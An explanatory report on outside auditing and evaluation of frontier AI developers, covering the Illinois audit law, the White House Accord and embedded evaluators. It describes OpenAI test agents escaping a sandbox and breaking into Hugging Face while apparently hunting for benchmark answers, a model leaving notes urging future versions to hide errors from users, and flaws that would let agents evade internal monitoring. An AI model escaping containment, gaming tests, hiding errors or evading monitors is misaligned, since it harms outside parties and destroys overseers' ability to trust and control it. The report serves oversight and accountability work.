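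None of these measures would stop a company from withdrawing without the public knowing. To prevent that, the evaluator could name the participants at the start and report any later withdrawal. Fewer than four companies might have joined METR's pilot on those terms, since participation was voluntary. A legal requirement to take part would largely solve that problem.

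## Evaluators working inside OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated computer environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In September, six technology companies promised at the White House to have outsiders check their safety controls, and by November both OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged for evaluators to work inside their companies. Most of these evaluators will test models or study why they misbehave. An auditor of safety management would check whether the company follows its own safety rules, and the new agreements contain little about that.

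### What OpenAI's controls failed to prevent

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's investigators believe an agent guessed the site might hold the answers and went looking for them instead of solving the problem it was given. The investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed connected to such tests.

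More than one safeguard had to fail for this to happen. The test environment, or sandbox, had a route to the outside world, and OpenAI was running the main model involved, an internal research model, with reduced safeguards. The agents were active inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, five days before OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible.

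Testing OpenAI's public products would have given little warning, because the danger came from how the company used models internally. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that OpenAI later found its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the same setup as the public ChatGPT.

### Investigating a failure and auditing controls

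Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, investigated the incident. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first let them work on site for two days, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than people. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said that the agents' output often left out key details or was wrong.

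An investigator works back from a known failure to its causes, while an auditor giving an opinion on controls picks occasions from across a period and checks whether the controls worked each time. The three researchers could explain how agents got out of one sandbox, but their explanation would not show how often OpenAI's other sandboxes had contained agents that year. To estimate a failure rate, an auditor would need to know both how many tests OpenAI had run and how many had gone wrong.

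Investigators have the advantage of knowing where to look. Talisman's review of the Chalk River reactor and the Safety Board's report on Lac-Mégantic both went much deeper than earlier audits had. But an investigation happens only after someone has noticed a failure, and it usually doesn't examine controls that had no part in that failure.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance. Bonta is asking the court to order changes, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. No court has ruled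 on the allegations.

The state alleges that OpenAI had published 27 cases in which it lost control of agents, but had told the state's investigators of more than 80. If so, the public knew of at most about a third of them. IBTimes UK noted that the higher figure does not mean there were 80 successful attacks. These allegations bear on what an auditor should ask for, because an auditor entitled to a full list of incidents could have compared it with what the company had published.

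The state also alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, another agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours until staff intervened. If that is right, the alarm worked but was not designed to trigger a shutdown, and an auditor who tested only whether alarms went off would have missed this weakness.

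OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that California's suit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

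### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company that develops frontier models is to have four layers of control, which the National Law Review describes:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The Accord names cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models gaining access to computer systems in unintended ways.
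2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the reports from both and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

The third layer comes close to an audit of operating effectiveness, but the Accord does not specify who decides what a control is intended to do. If the company decides, it can choose an aim that is easy to meet, as Facebook could when its managers wrote the criteria for PwC. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" also allows a company to hire someone to test its models and never have its processes audited.

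The Accord is not legally binding and carries no penalties. It does not set qualifications for auditors, say how independent they must be, or require anyone to publish the auditors' reports. The board committee must make sure problems are fixed, but the Accord does not say what the committee must do if, for example, an auditor finds a serious fault a week before a release. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the Accord suggests it might make sense to turn the four layers into law later.

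### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic had already gone further than the Accord would. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would give outsiders similar access. Six days later Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, would lead the work.

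Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) assigns Accenture to evaluate models, deliberately try to make them misbehave, assess whether they follow their developers' intentions, and test safeguards. These tasks all test models and their protections. The announcement also says that embedded evaluators in general can verify whether a company keeps its safety commitments, which would be much closer to an audit.

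Anthropic promises evaluators access comparable to an employee's, which would let them watch a model being trained, follow decisions about its release, and talk to staff. But Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings, so it is unclear how much the public will learn from Accenture's work.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, though Anthropic thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. The agreement is not exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reported that Anthropic would appoint other evaluators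 and that Accenture would do similar work for other developers.

### OpenAI's four evaluators

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which all specialise in studying AI models. OpenAI said the assessments covered by these agreements supported its commitments under the Accord.

| Evaluator | Task | Main access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, intermediate versions, training data and records of flagged behaviour |
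| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its own tests may have missed | Intermediate versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of whether trained models behave as intended | Selected models, the tests and their results, and safety documents |
| Goodfire | Finding and correcting unwanted behaviour during training | The internal workings of models, through Goodfire's own software |

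Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their controls, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. Subversion is a plausible concern because OpenAI itself found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving notes advising future versions of itself to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

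OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not just because the information is unfavourable. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest candidates, and follow-up questions about confidential matters must go through OpenAI.

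Apollo will publish two reports. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If an engineer told Apollo that a team had skipped a test, and no record showed this, Apollo could publish the claim only if OpenAI confirmed it. Apollo could still say that OpenAI had refused to confirm something and explain how that limited its conclusions.

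METR can set its own priorities within the training run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the scope is narrower than the survey METR proposed in October. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle to a second assessment covering OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not agreed on its scope. Transluce's engagement lasts six weeks, and it will not be able to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to thezvi. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

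METR takes no payment for its assessments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* does not mention any fees for the other three firms. Apollo has assessed models for OpenAI before, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and for Meta, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*. Repeat work gives an evaluator useful experience and a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down because it thought it could do more good as a separate company.

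thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that their access was nothing like an employee's, since they cannot read the company's internal messages and can speak only to certain staff. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, added that OpenAI approves the members of some of the research teams. OpenAI says it developed the terms with advice from the evaluators, to balance deep access against security and confidentiality.

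### Which arrangements are audits

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes an evaluation, which is a particular test, from an assessment, which is a broader judgement about whether the evidence supports a claim. An assurance engagement is more demanding than either because it requires formal criteria and a stated level of assurance.

None of the announced arrangements clearly meets that standard. Apollo's comes closest, because Apollo will compare evidence with four stated claims and publish its conclusions. But Apollo has not promised reasonable or limited assurance, and OpenAI limits which models, periods and employees Apollo can examine. An accountant might have to report these limits as a scope limitation. Apollo has promised to list the questions it could not assess, which would give readers much of the same information.

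One of the four claims, that models have never attempted subversion during internal use, would be hard for any auditor to confirm. Apollo would have to read every record and recognise every attempt. If it reads a sample, it can only put an upper limit on how often attempts occur.

METR's study of the training run is an open-ended search for problems. It may find failures that an auditor with a checklist would miss, but finding none will not amount to an opinion that OpenAI's controls worked. Goodfire is doing research for OpenAI, and Accenture's announced tasks are tests. Transluce is reviewing tests that OpenAI uses to judge its models, so its work is a review of a control's design.

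Transluce's next assessment, which it plans to carry out over about eight weeks in early 2027, would be closer to a process audit because it includes how test results inform OpenAI's decisions to release models. An evaluator with access to past decisions could check whether bad results had ever delayed a release. thezvi pointed out that none of the four is currently checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

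### The first results

METR and Redwood Research had already tried this kind of access at OpenAI, in an exercise separate from their investigation of the Hugging Face incident. From 21 July to 11 August, each sent one researcher to look for ways around the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The researchers could read internal code and documents and question some technical staff. OpenAI had them escorted on site, and they worked on its devices, which never left the building.

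The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Another could have let OpenAI's coding agents bypass their restrictions and do anything the person running them was allowed to do. They also found two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents.

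They estimated that the system could monitor only 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a more powerful model, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. If the monitor catches nine in ten harmful actions in the traffic it covers, and harmful actions are spread evenly across all traffic, it would catch between 68% and 85% of them overall. An agent that knew which traffic went unmonitored could avoid detection much more often.

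This result is the closest so far to an audit, because it concerns a control rather than a model. It covers the system up to and including 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while the researchers worked. OpenAI said it had since fixed every vulnerability that affected the safeguards in use, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes. Transport Canada's failure to check the corrections MMA promised shows why a second visit matters.

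OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose whether it had done so. They said they expected more openness in future evaluations.

### What independence requires

On the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers, including the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter with three minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should not have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on what it finds.

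Accenture appears to fail the second condition. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a multi-year partnership with Accenture. The two companies formed a joint business group, about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude, and Accenture would help sell Claude to large companies. A damaging report on Claude's safety could therefore reduce Accenture's own sales. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, neither company's press release on embedded evaluation addressed this conflict of interest.

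The letter does not rule out payment by the company under evaluation, as long as the payment does not depend on the findings. This condition is fairly weak, because a company can pay the full fee for a critical report and still give next year's work to someone else. Accenture's size may protect it from this pressure, since no single evaluation contract is likely to decide its future, but its much larger business of selling AI to companies gives it more to lose.

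Evaluators who take no money from the companies can still have ties to them. According to NPR, METR disclosed that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with staff at AI companies. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, thinks such connections are hard to avoid because people with the necessary expertise will probably have worked with one another.

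Companies can also weaken an evaluation by allowing too little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release but got four. According to a voluntary standard adopted by several evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its work, and even a completely impartial evaluator could not have carried out the full assessment in that time.

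### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face incident. The ostensible reason, according to thezvi, was that they had shared information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety. thezvi took no position on whether the dismissals were justified.

The three have since criticised the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise of employee-level access, and say the arrangement makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access in the week of the dismissal, and asking colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate for access that Altman had already promised publicly.

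A company has to be able to discipline staff who leak its secrets, and outsiders lack the evidence to judge this case. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they could make other employees more cautious about talking to evaluators. Apollo depends on those conversations to learn things nobody has written down.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how much it matters who pays the auditor comes from factories in India. Many industrial plants in Gujarat had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their pollution and report the results to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, at 473 of these plants. About half the plants, chosen at random, came under new rules, and the rest stayed under the old ones.

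Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and a central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee. Independent engineers repeated the auditors' measurements at some plants, which is known as back-checking. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

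Auditors working under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Plants responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules and were more honest under the new ones, which suggests that incentives mattered more than the auditors' character.

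The Gujarat experiment supports the worry about auditors whom companies choose and pay, but it cannot fully separate the effects of its reforms. Every plant under the new rules got random assignment of auditors, central payment and back-checks together, and only the bonus for accuracy came later. Central payment might have achieved little without the back-checks, which repeated the auditors' measurements. Anthropic's suggestion of pooled funding would adopt one part of this package, and the experiment does not show how much of the benefit that part would bring.

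Random assignment and back-checks would be harder to copy. Random assignment needs many auditors who can do the same job, but according to NPR there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world, and they have different specialities. Back-checks work well for chimney readings because two competent people should get the same result. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon varied more than twentyfold depending on how METR treated cheating, so a second evaluator could honestly reach a very different figure. Simpler facts, such as the share of agent traffic that a company monitors or whether it has fixed a known vulnerability, would be much easier to back-check.

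Gujarat's regulator could also punish plants that broke the limits, so the plants had a reason to pollute less once auditors began to report accurately. A company that ignores an evaluator's findings under the Accord faces no legal penalty. The plants also could not keep out the auditors assigned to them, whereas METR has to negotiate for access even though it takes no payment. Even with pooled funding, AI companies could refuse evaluators access unless the evaluators had a legal right to enter.

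## The Illinois law requiring yearly audits of AI developers

From January 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year and give it access to their records. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state law of its kind, after California's and New York's, and the first to require audits. The auditor will report whether the developer has complied with the law, but much of the law requires the developer to follow a safety framework that it writes itself.

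### Which companies need an audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It requires audits only of "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company that qualifies after the start date has 90 days before the requirement applies.

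Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a few models exceed the computing threshold today, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. It also notes that the law applies to developers based outside Illinois if people in the state can use their models.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, but in that year large developers mainly have to register with the state and pay a fee. Legislators moved the start of the audits from 2027 to 2028 before passing the bill.

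### What the auditor must examine

Each large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

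The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models internally. The company must review the framework every year and publish a justification for any material change. It must also publish a report on each new model and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use.

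The auditor reports on compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which contains all of these duties. The duties to report serious incidents to the state and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the company reported every incident. Failing to report an incident is the kind of omission California alleges against OpenAI. Illinois may accept compliance with a federal law instead of its own, but only if the federal law requires audits that cover incident reporting.

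The auditor must state whether the company has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. The report must also contain a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have the power to do their jobs. FTI examined the same question in its audit of X.

The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" normally refers to the standards for auditing financial statements. The Act does not name a standard for auditing safety or specify whether the auditor must give reasonable or limited assurance. Two auditors could do very different amounts of work and both claim to have met the requirement. Readers will have to compare the descriptions of methods that the Act requires the reports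 to include.

The Act also doesn't specify what period an audit must cover. The duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor begin on the same day, so an auditor who reported in early 2028 would have almost no evidence of how the company had followed its framework under the law.

### Independence and access

The developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. State officials do not approve the auditor, whereas the FTC had to approve Facebook's assessors. The Act does not define "financial interest". If the term covers only shares and loans, Accenture could audit Anthropic while helping to sell Claude.

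The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. This is much stronger than the access METR has had to negotiate. But the EU gives platform auditors an explicit right to question staff and use test environments, while the Illinois law mentions only materials. An auditor who wanted to interview an engineer or rerun a test might have to argue that the right to materials covers it.

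The company can make the auditor read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions serve a reasonable security purpose. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. But an auditor who cannot keep copies may later struggle to show what evidence supported the audit opinion.

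### Who sees the full report

The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It can remove information to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the information itself.

Under the Act, the company sends a redacted report to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. If they ask for access to the report, the company can still apply its redactions. It must keep the unredacted copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says that the agency and Attorney General will receive the full reports, but the text of the Act contradicts this.

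The Act exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps through a lawsuit. But no outsider will routinely check the company's redactions against the original. The auditor could, but the Act does not require a statement like METR's on whether the missing material affects the conclusions.

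### Penalties

The law caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company can be penalized for failing to have an audit, publishing a false statement about its compliance, or breaking its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue. For the smallest company that needs an audit, $3 million is about 0.6% of yearly revenue, and for the largest developers it is trivial.

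The Act penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks. Transport Canada was hampered because its officials thought they lacked this kind of power, and could make a railway write adequate procedures but not follow them. An Illinois auditor's finding that a company ignored its own rules could become evidence in a lawsuit. But an unfavourable report does not stop a company from releasing a model, and the Act has no penalty for rejecting the auditor's recommendations.

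Homewood and colleagues proposed minimal, more ambitious and comprehensive versions of a voluntary review. The Illinois law requires more publication than the comprehensive version, which would make only a summary public and share the detailed results privately. The law's consequences match those of the minimal version. The other two would have the company delay certain actions until it had complied in key areas.

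### When the company writes the criteria

The Act lists the subjects a framework must cover but does not set the company's risk thresholds or specify which safeguards are sufficient. A company must describe how it considers whether its safeguards are adequate before releasing a model. The auditor can check that it did so, but the Act does not require the auditor to decide whether the safeguards were adequate.

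The penalties may encourage developers to make vague promises. A developer risks $1 million if it promises to run a particular test before every release and forgets once, but very little if it promises to test "as appropriate". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) found that most of the 12 companies it studied already used such language for important decisions. It scored the frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries, and the median score was 18%. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

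Companies can also weaken a promise before an auditor checks it. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI's February 2025 framework committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards, but the August version dropped that commitment and replaced "would" with "may" in many places. An auditor applying the August version would have had less to check and fewer possible failures to report. Under the Illinois law, xAI would have had to publish a justification for material changes like these, but the auditor could not have faulted it simply for lowering its standards.

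Accounting standards rule out vague criteria, so an auditor who followed them could decline to give a conclusion on whether a company kept a promise to act "as appropriate", and say so in the report. Homewood and colleagues similarly suggest requiring reviewers to identify every commitment that needs a more precise definition. Companies could avoid vagueness by promising a specific action under a specific condition.

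The Act also gives auditors a way to examine questions of substance. Section 10 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. An auditor checking compliance with the whole section would have to consider whether the company's public claims about risk matched its internal evidence. METR made this kind of comparison for Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. It is uncertain how far auditors will pursue such questions, because legislators did not specify this.

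### What developers had already promised

Stelling and colleagues also compared what developers had promised voluntarily about external audits.

| Company | Commitment on outside review | Score |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | Annual external audits of compliance with its framework | 90% |
| Anthropic | Third-party compliance reviews about once a year | 75% |
| OpenAI | Outside checks of security controls and stress tests of safeguards, but no audit of compliance with its framework | 50% |
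| Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI | Possible use of outside experts, but no commitment to an independent audit | 10% each |

Anthropic limited its reviews to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could have reported whether the company prepared a risk assessment on time, but not whether its safeguards worked. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

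Developers have since revised some of these documents. Anthropic's third version dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally, although Stelling and colleagues credit the company with explaining the change at length. OpenAI released a new Frontier Governance Framework, designed to fit the three state laws, in May 2026, on the day the Illinois House passed the bill. The scores are therefore based on earlier promises, and either company's terms for outside review may have changed. From 2028, a large developer will need a yearly audit regardless of what its framework says about outside review.

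### A hypothetical audit of one promise

Suppose a developer's framework promises that it will deploy no model until the model passes a specified risk test and a named officer approves. The test measures whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, and a model passes if it scores below a threshold. The audit covers 2028.

Homewood and colleagues describe how a company can turn a broad promise into specific controls that a reviewer can mark as implemented or not. Here the auditor checks four things for every release:

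1. The company ran the version of the test named in the framework.
2. It tested the same version of the model that it released.
3. The score was below the threshold then in force.
4. The officer saw the result and approved the release before any customer could use the model.

The population is every deployment during the year. The company supplies a list of 12. The auditor compares the list with public announcements, customers' bills and server records, and finds two more. One was a preview for 40 customers, and the other was an update that the company had considered too small to count. Because there are only 14 deployments, the auditor examines all of them.

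For each release, the auditor inspects the raw test output, checks whether the tested and released models have the same identifier, and compares the times of the test, the approval and the first customer's access. The auditor also interviews the officer and the testers, and watches staff repeat a few of the tests.

Twelve releases pass all four checks. The preview does not, because customers got it two days before the officer approved it. The company argues that the preview wasn't a deployment because the Act's definition excludes access given mainly for research, development or evaluation. The auditor reads the contracts and usage records, finds that customers were using the model for ordinary work, and records an exception. If the auditor had accepted the company's reading, there would have been no exception to report, much as AECL's unfinished work disappeared when its managers redefined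 the reactor upgrades.

The update is the other exception. The company tested it, trained it further, and released it without testing it again. The model passed when staff repeated the test a month later, but nobody knew at release that it would.

The officer had approved each release on condition that staff review, within a day, every conversation the company's monitoring system flagged. The system flagged 200,000 conversations in 2028, far too many for the auditor to read, so the auditor picks 299 at random and finds that staff reviewed them all on time. This supports a claim that staff missed the deadline in fewer than 1% of cases, which could still mean almost 2,000 conversations. The auditor cannot tell from the sample how many dangerous conversations the system failed to flag.

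The auditor could now consider three opinions.

| Subject | Possible wording | Does the evidence support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | "In our opinion, except for the two releases described, the company deployed no model in 2028 before it had passed the specified test and the named officer had approved it." | Yes |
| Adequacy of design | "In our opinion, the test and its threshold were suitably designed to stop the release of models that could help a novice make a biological weapon." | No |
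| Achieved safety | "In our opinion, the models deployed in 2028 posed no unacceptable catastrophic risk." | No |

The auditor can give the compliance opinion with reasonable assurance because it searched for unlisted releases and examined every release. Under the Act, the auditor decides whether two failures in 14 still count as substantial compliance. The company promised to deploy "no model" without these steps, so the auditor should report both failures even if it finds substantial compliance. It should also report the weakness in the company's controls that let staff give customers access without the officer's approval.

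To support the opinion on design, the auditor could ask biologists to review the test's questions and have testers try the test on a model already known to have the dangerous ability. Someone would also have to justify the threshold. The release files contain none of this evidence, but they do show that the framework doesn't expressly require a new test after further training, which is a design fault. The auditor can report that fault without that evidence, because one serious gap is enough to show that a design is inadequate.

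An opinion on safety would have to cover every catastrophic risk, including those from models the company used only internally, and would need a definition of "unacceptable". Checking more release files would not help the auditor meet either requirement.

The Illinois law requires the opinion on compliance. The auditor must assess internal controls, and so may comment on parts of the design, such as the officer's power to refuse a release, but not necessarily on whether the threshold is strict enough.

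### Standards and qualified auditors

TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to the audits while the bill was in committee. Its representative Ninia Linero said private firms would make highly subjective decisions "without established national standards, certifications, or clear regulatory guardrails", according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, which passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5.

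TechNet's objection is strong where the auditor has to judge matters such as how empowered senior staff are, or decide what "substantially complied" means. It is much weaker for a promise like the one in the hypothetical audit, because an auditor can check whether an officer signed a form before a release without a national standard. Much of the remaining subjectivity will come from the developers' frameworks, and developers can reduce it by writing clearer ones.

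The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that legislators had looked into whether firms could do the work. He pointed to a growing number of small specialist firms and to the large international accounting firms. This reasonably answered the worry that developers would have nobody to hire, but these firms would not necessarily apply the same standard.

Homewood and colleagues rated how suitable six types of firm are for reviewing compliance with a safety framework. The table shows three of their five criteria.

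| Type of firm | Knowledge of frontier AI | Experience of compliance reviews | Ability to handle sensitive information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four largest accounting firms | Low | High | High |
| AI evaluation firms | High | Low | Medium |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms | Low | Medium | High |
| Consulting firms | Low | Low | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium |

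These ratings are the researchers' judgements from 2025, not measurements, and some evaluators have since gained relevant experience. METR, for example, has examined the controls on OpenAI's internal agents. But no type of firm was rated "high" on all three. Bramwell (2026) writes in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the statute "describes a profession that does not exist".

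An early version of the bill said so little about auditors' qualifications that the Senate Republican leader, John Curran, complained that his next-door neighbour could be one, according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. Legislators then added a requirement that the auditor have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The law does not provide for an examination, licence or official list of auditors. The developer decides who is competent, and the Attorney General could challenge the choice only afterwards.

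The rule allows an accounting firm to lead the audit and hire an evaluation firm for the technical work, which seems to be the most promising arrangement. Homewood and colleagues warn that sharing the work can make it unclear who is responsible. Illinois reduces that risk by requiring the lead auditor to sign the report and certify its results.

### Proposals to register or license auditors

In 2025, California legislators proposed two bills that would give auditors an official status. As proposed that year, AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would give the public a way to report their misconduct, while SB 813 would have the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify how well developers managed risk. Enrolment would make auditors easier to trace and discipline, but designation would come closer to a judgement that they were competent.

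The federal FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would change both the auditors' status and their task. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would set national standards for independent audits, with duties that depend on the developer's size. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this approach to verification and campaigns for it, says the government would license competing auditors and could revoke the licence of any whose work proved unreliable.

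These organisations would have to decide whether a company's safety protocols were rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The evidence in the hypothetical audit could not support such an opinion on adequacy. OpenAI favours the audit requirement but has not endorsed the whole bill.

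Judging developers against a public standard would stop them from passing by writing easy rules for themselves. But if each verifier has its own view of acceptable risk, developers could hire the most lenient one. The threat of losing their licence is meant to deter verifiers from being lenient, but catastrophes are so rare that a careless verifier could work for years before one exposed it. The government would do better to repeat some of the verifiers' work itself, as the engineers in Gujarat did with auditors' pollution readings.

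The bill could also displace the Illinois audits. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that the bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November. The office of Lori Trahan, who introduced the bill with him, said it would bring the frontier safety laws of Illinois, California and New York under federal control.

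## Proposed assurance levels and the pace of change at AI developers

The Illinois law does not specify how much work an auditor must do or how much it may rely on the company's claims without checking them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) had already proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) showing how much readers can rely on an audit of a frontier developer. The higher levels would take months or years, but developers can change their models and rules within weeks.

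### The institute behind the proposal

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in 2025 and launched it publicly in January 2026. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he describes it as a think tank that wants to make outside audits of frontier AI effective and universal. It plans some pilot audits but does not aim to become an audit firm.

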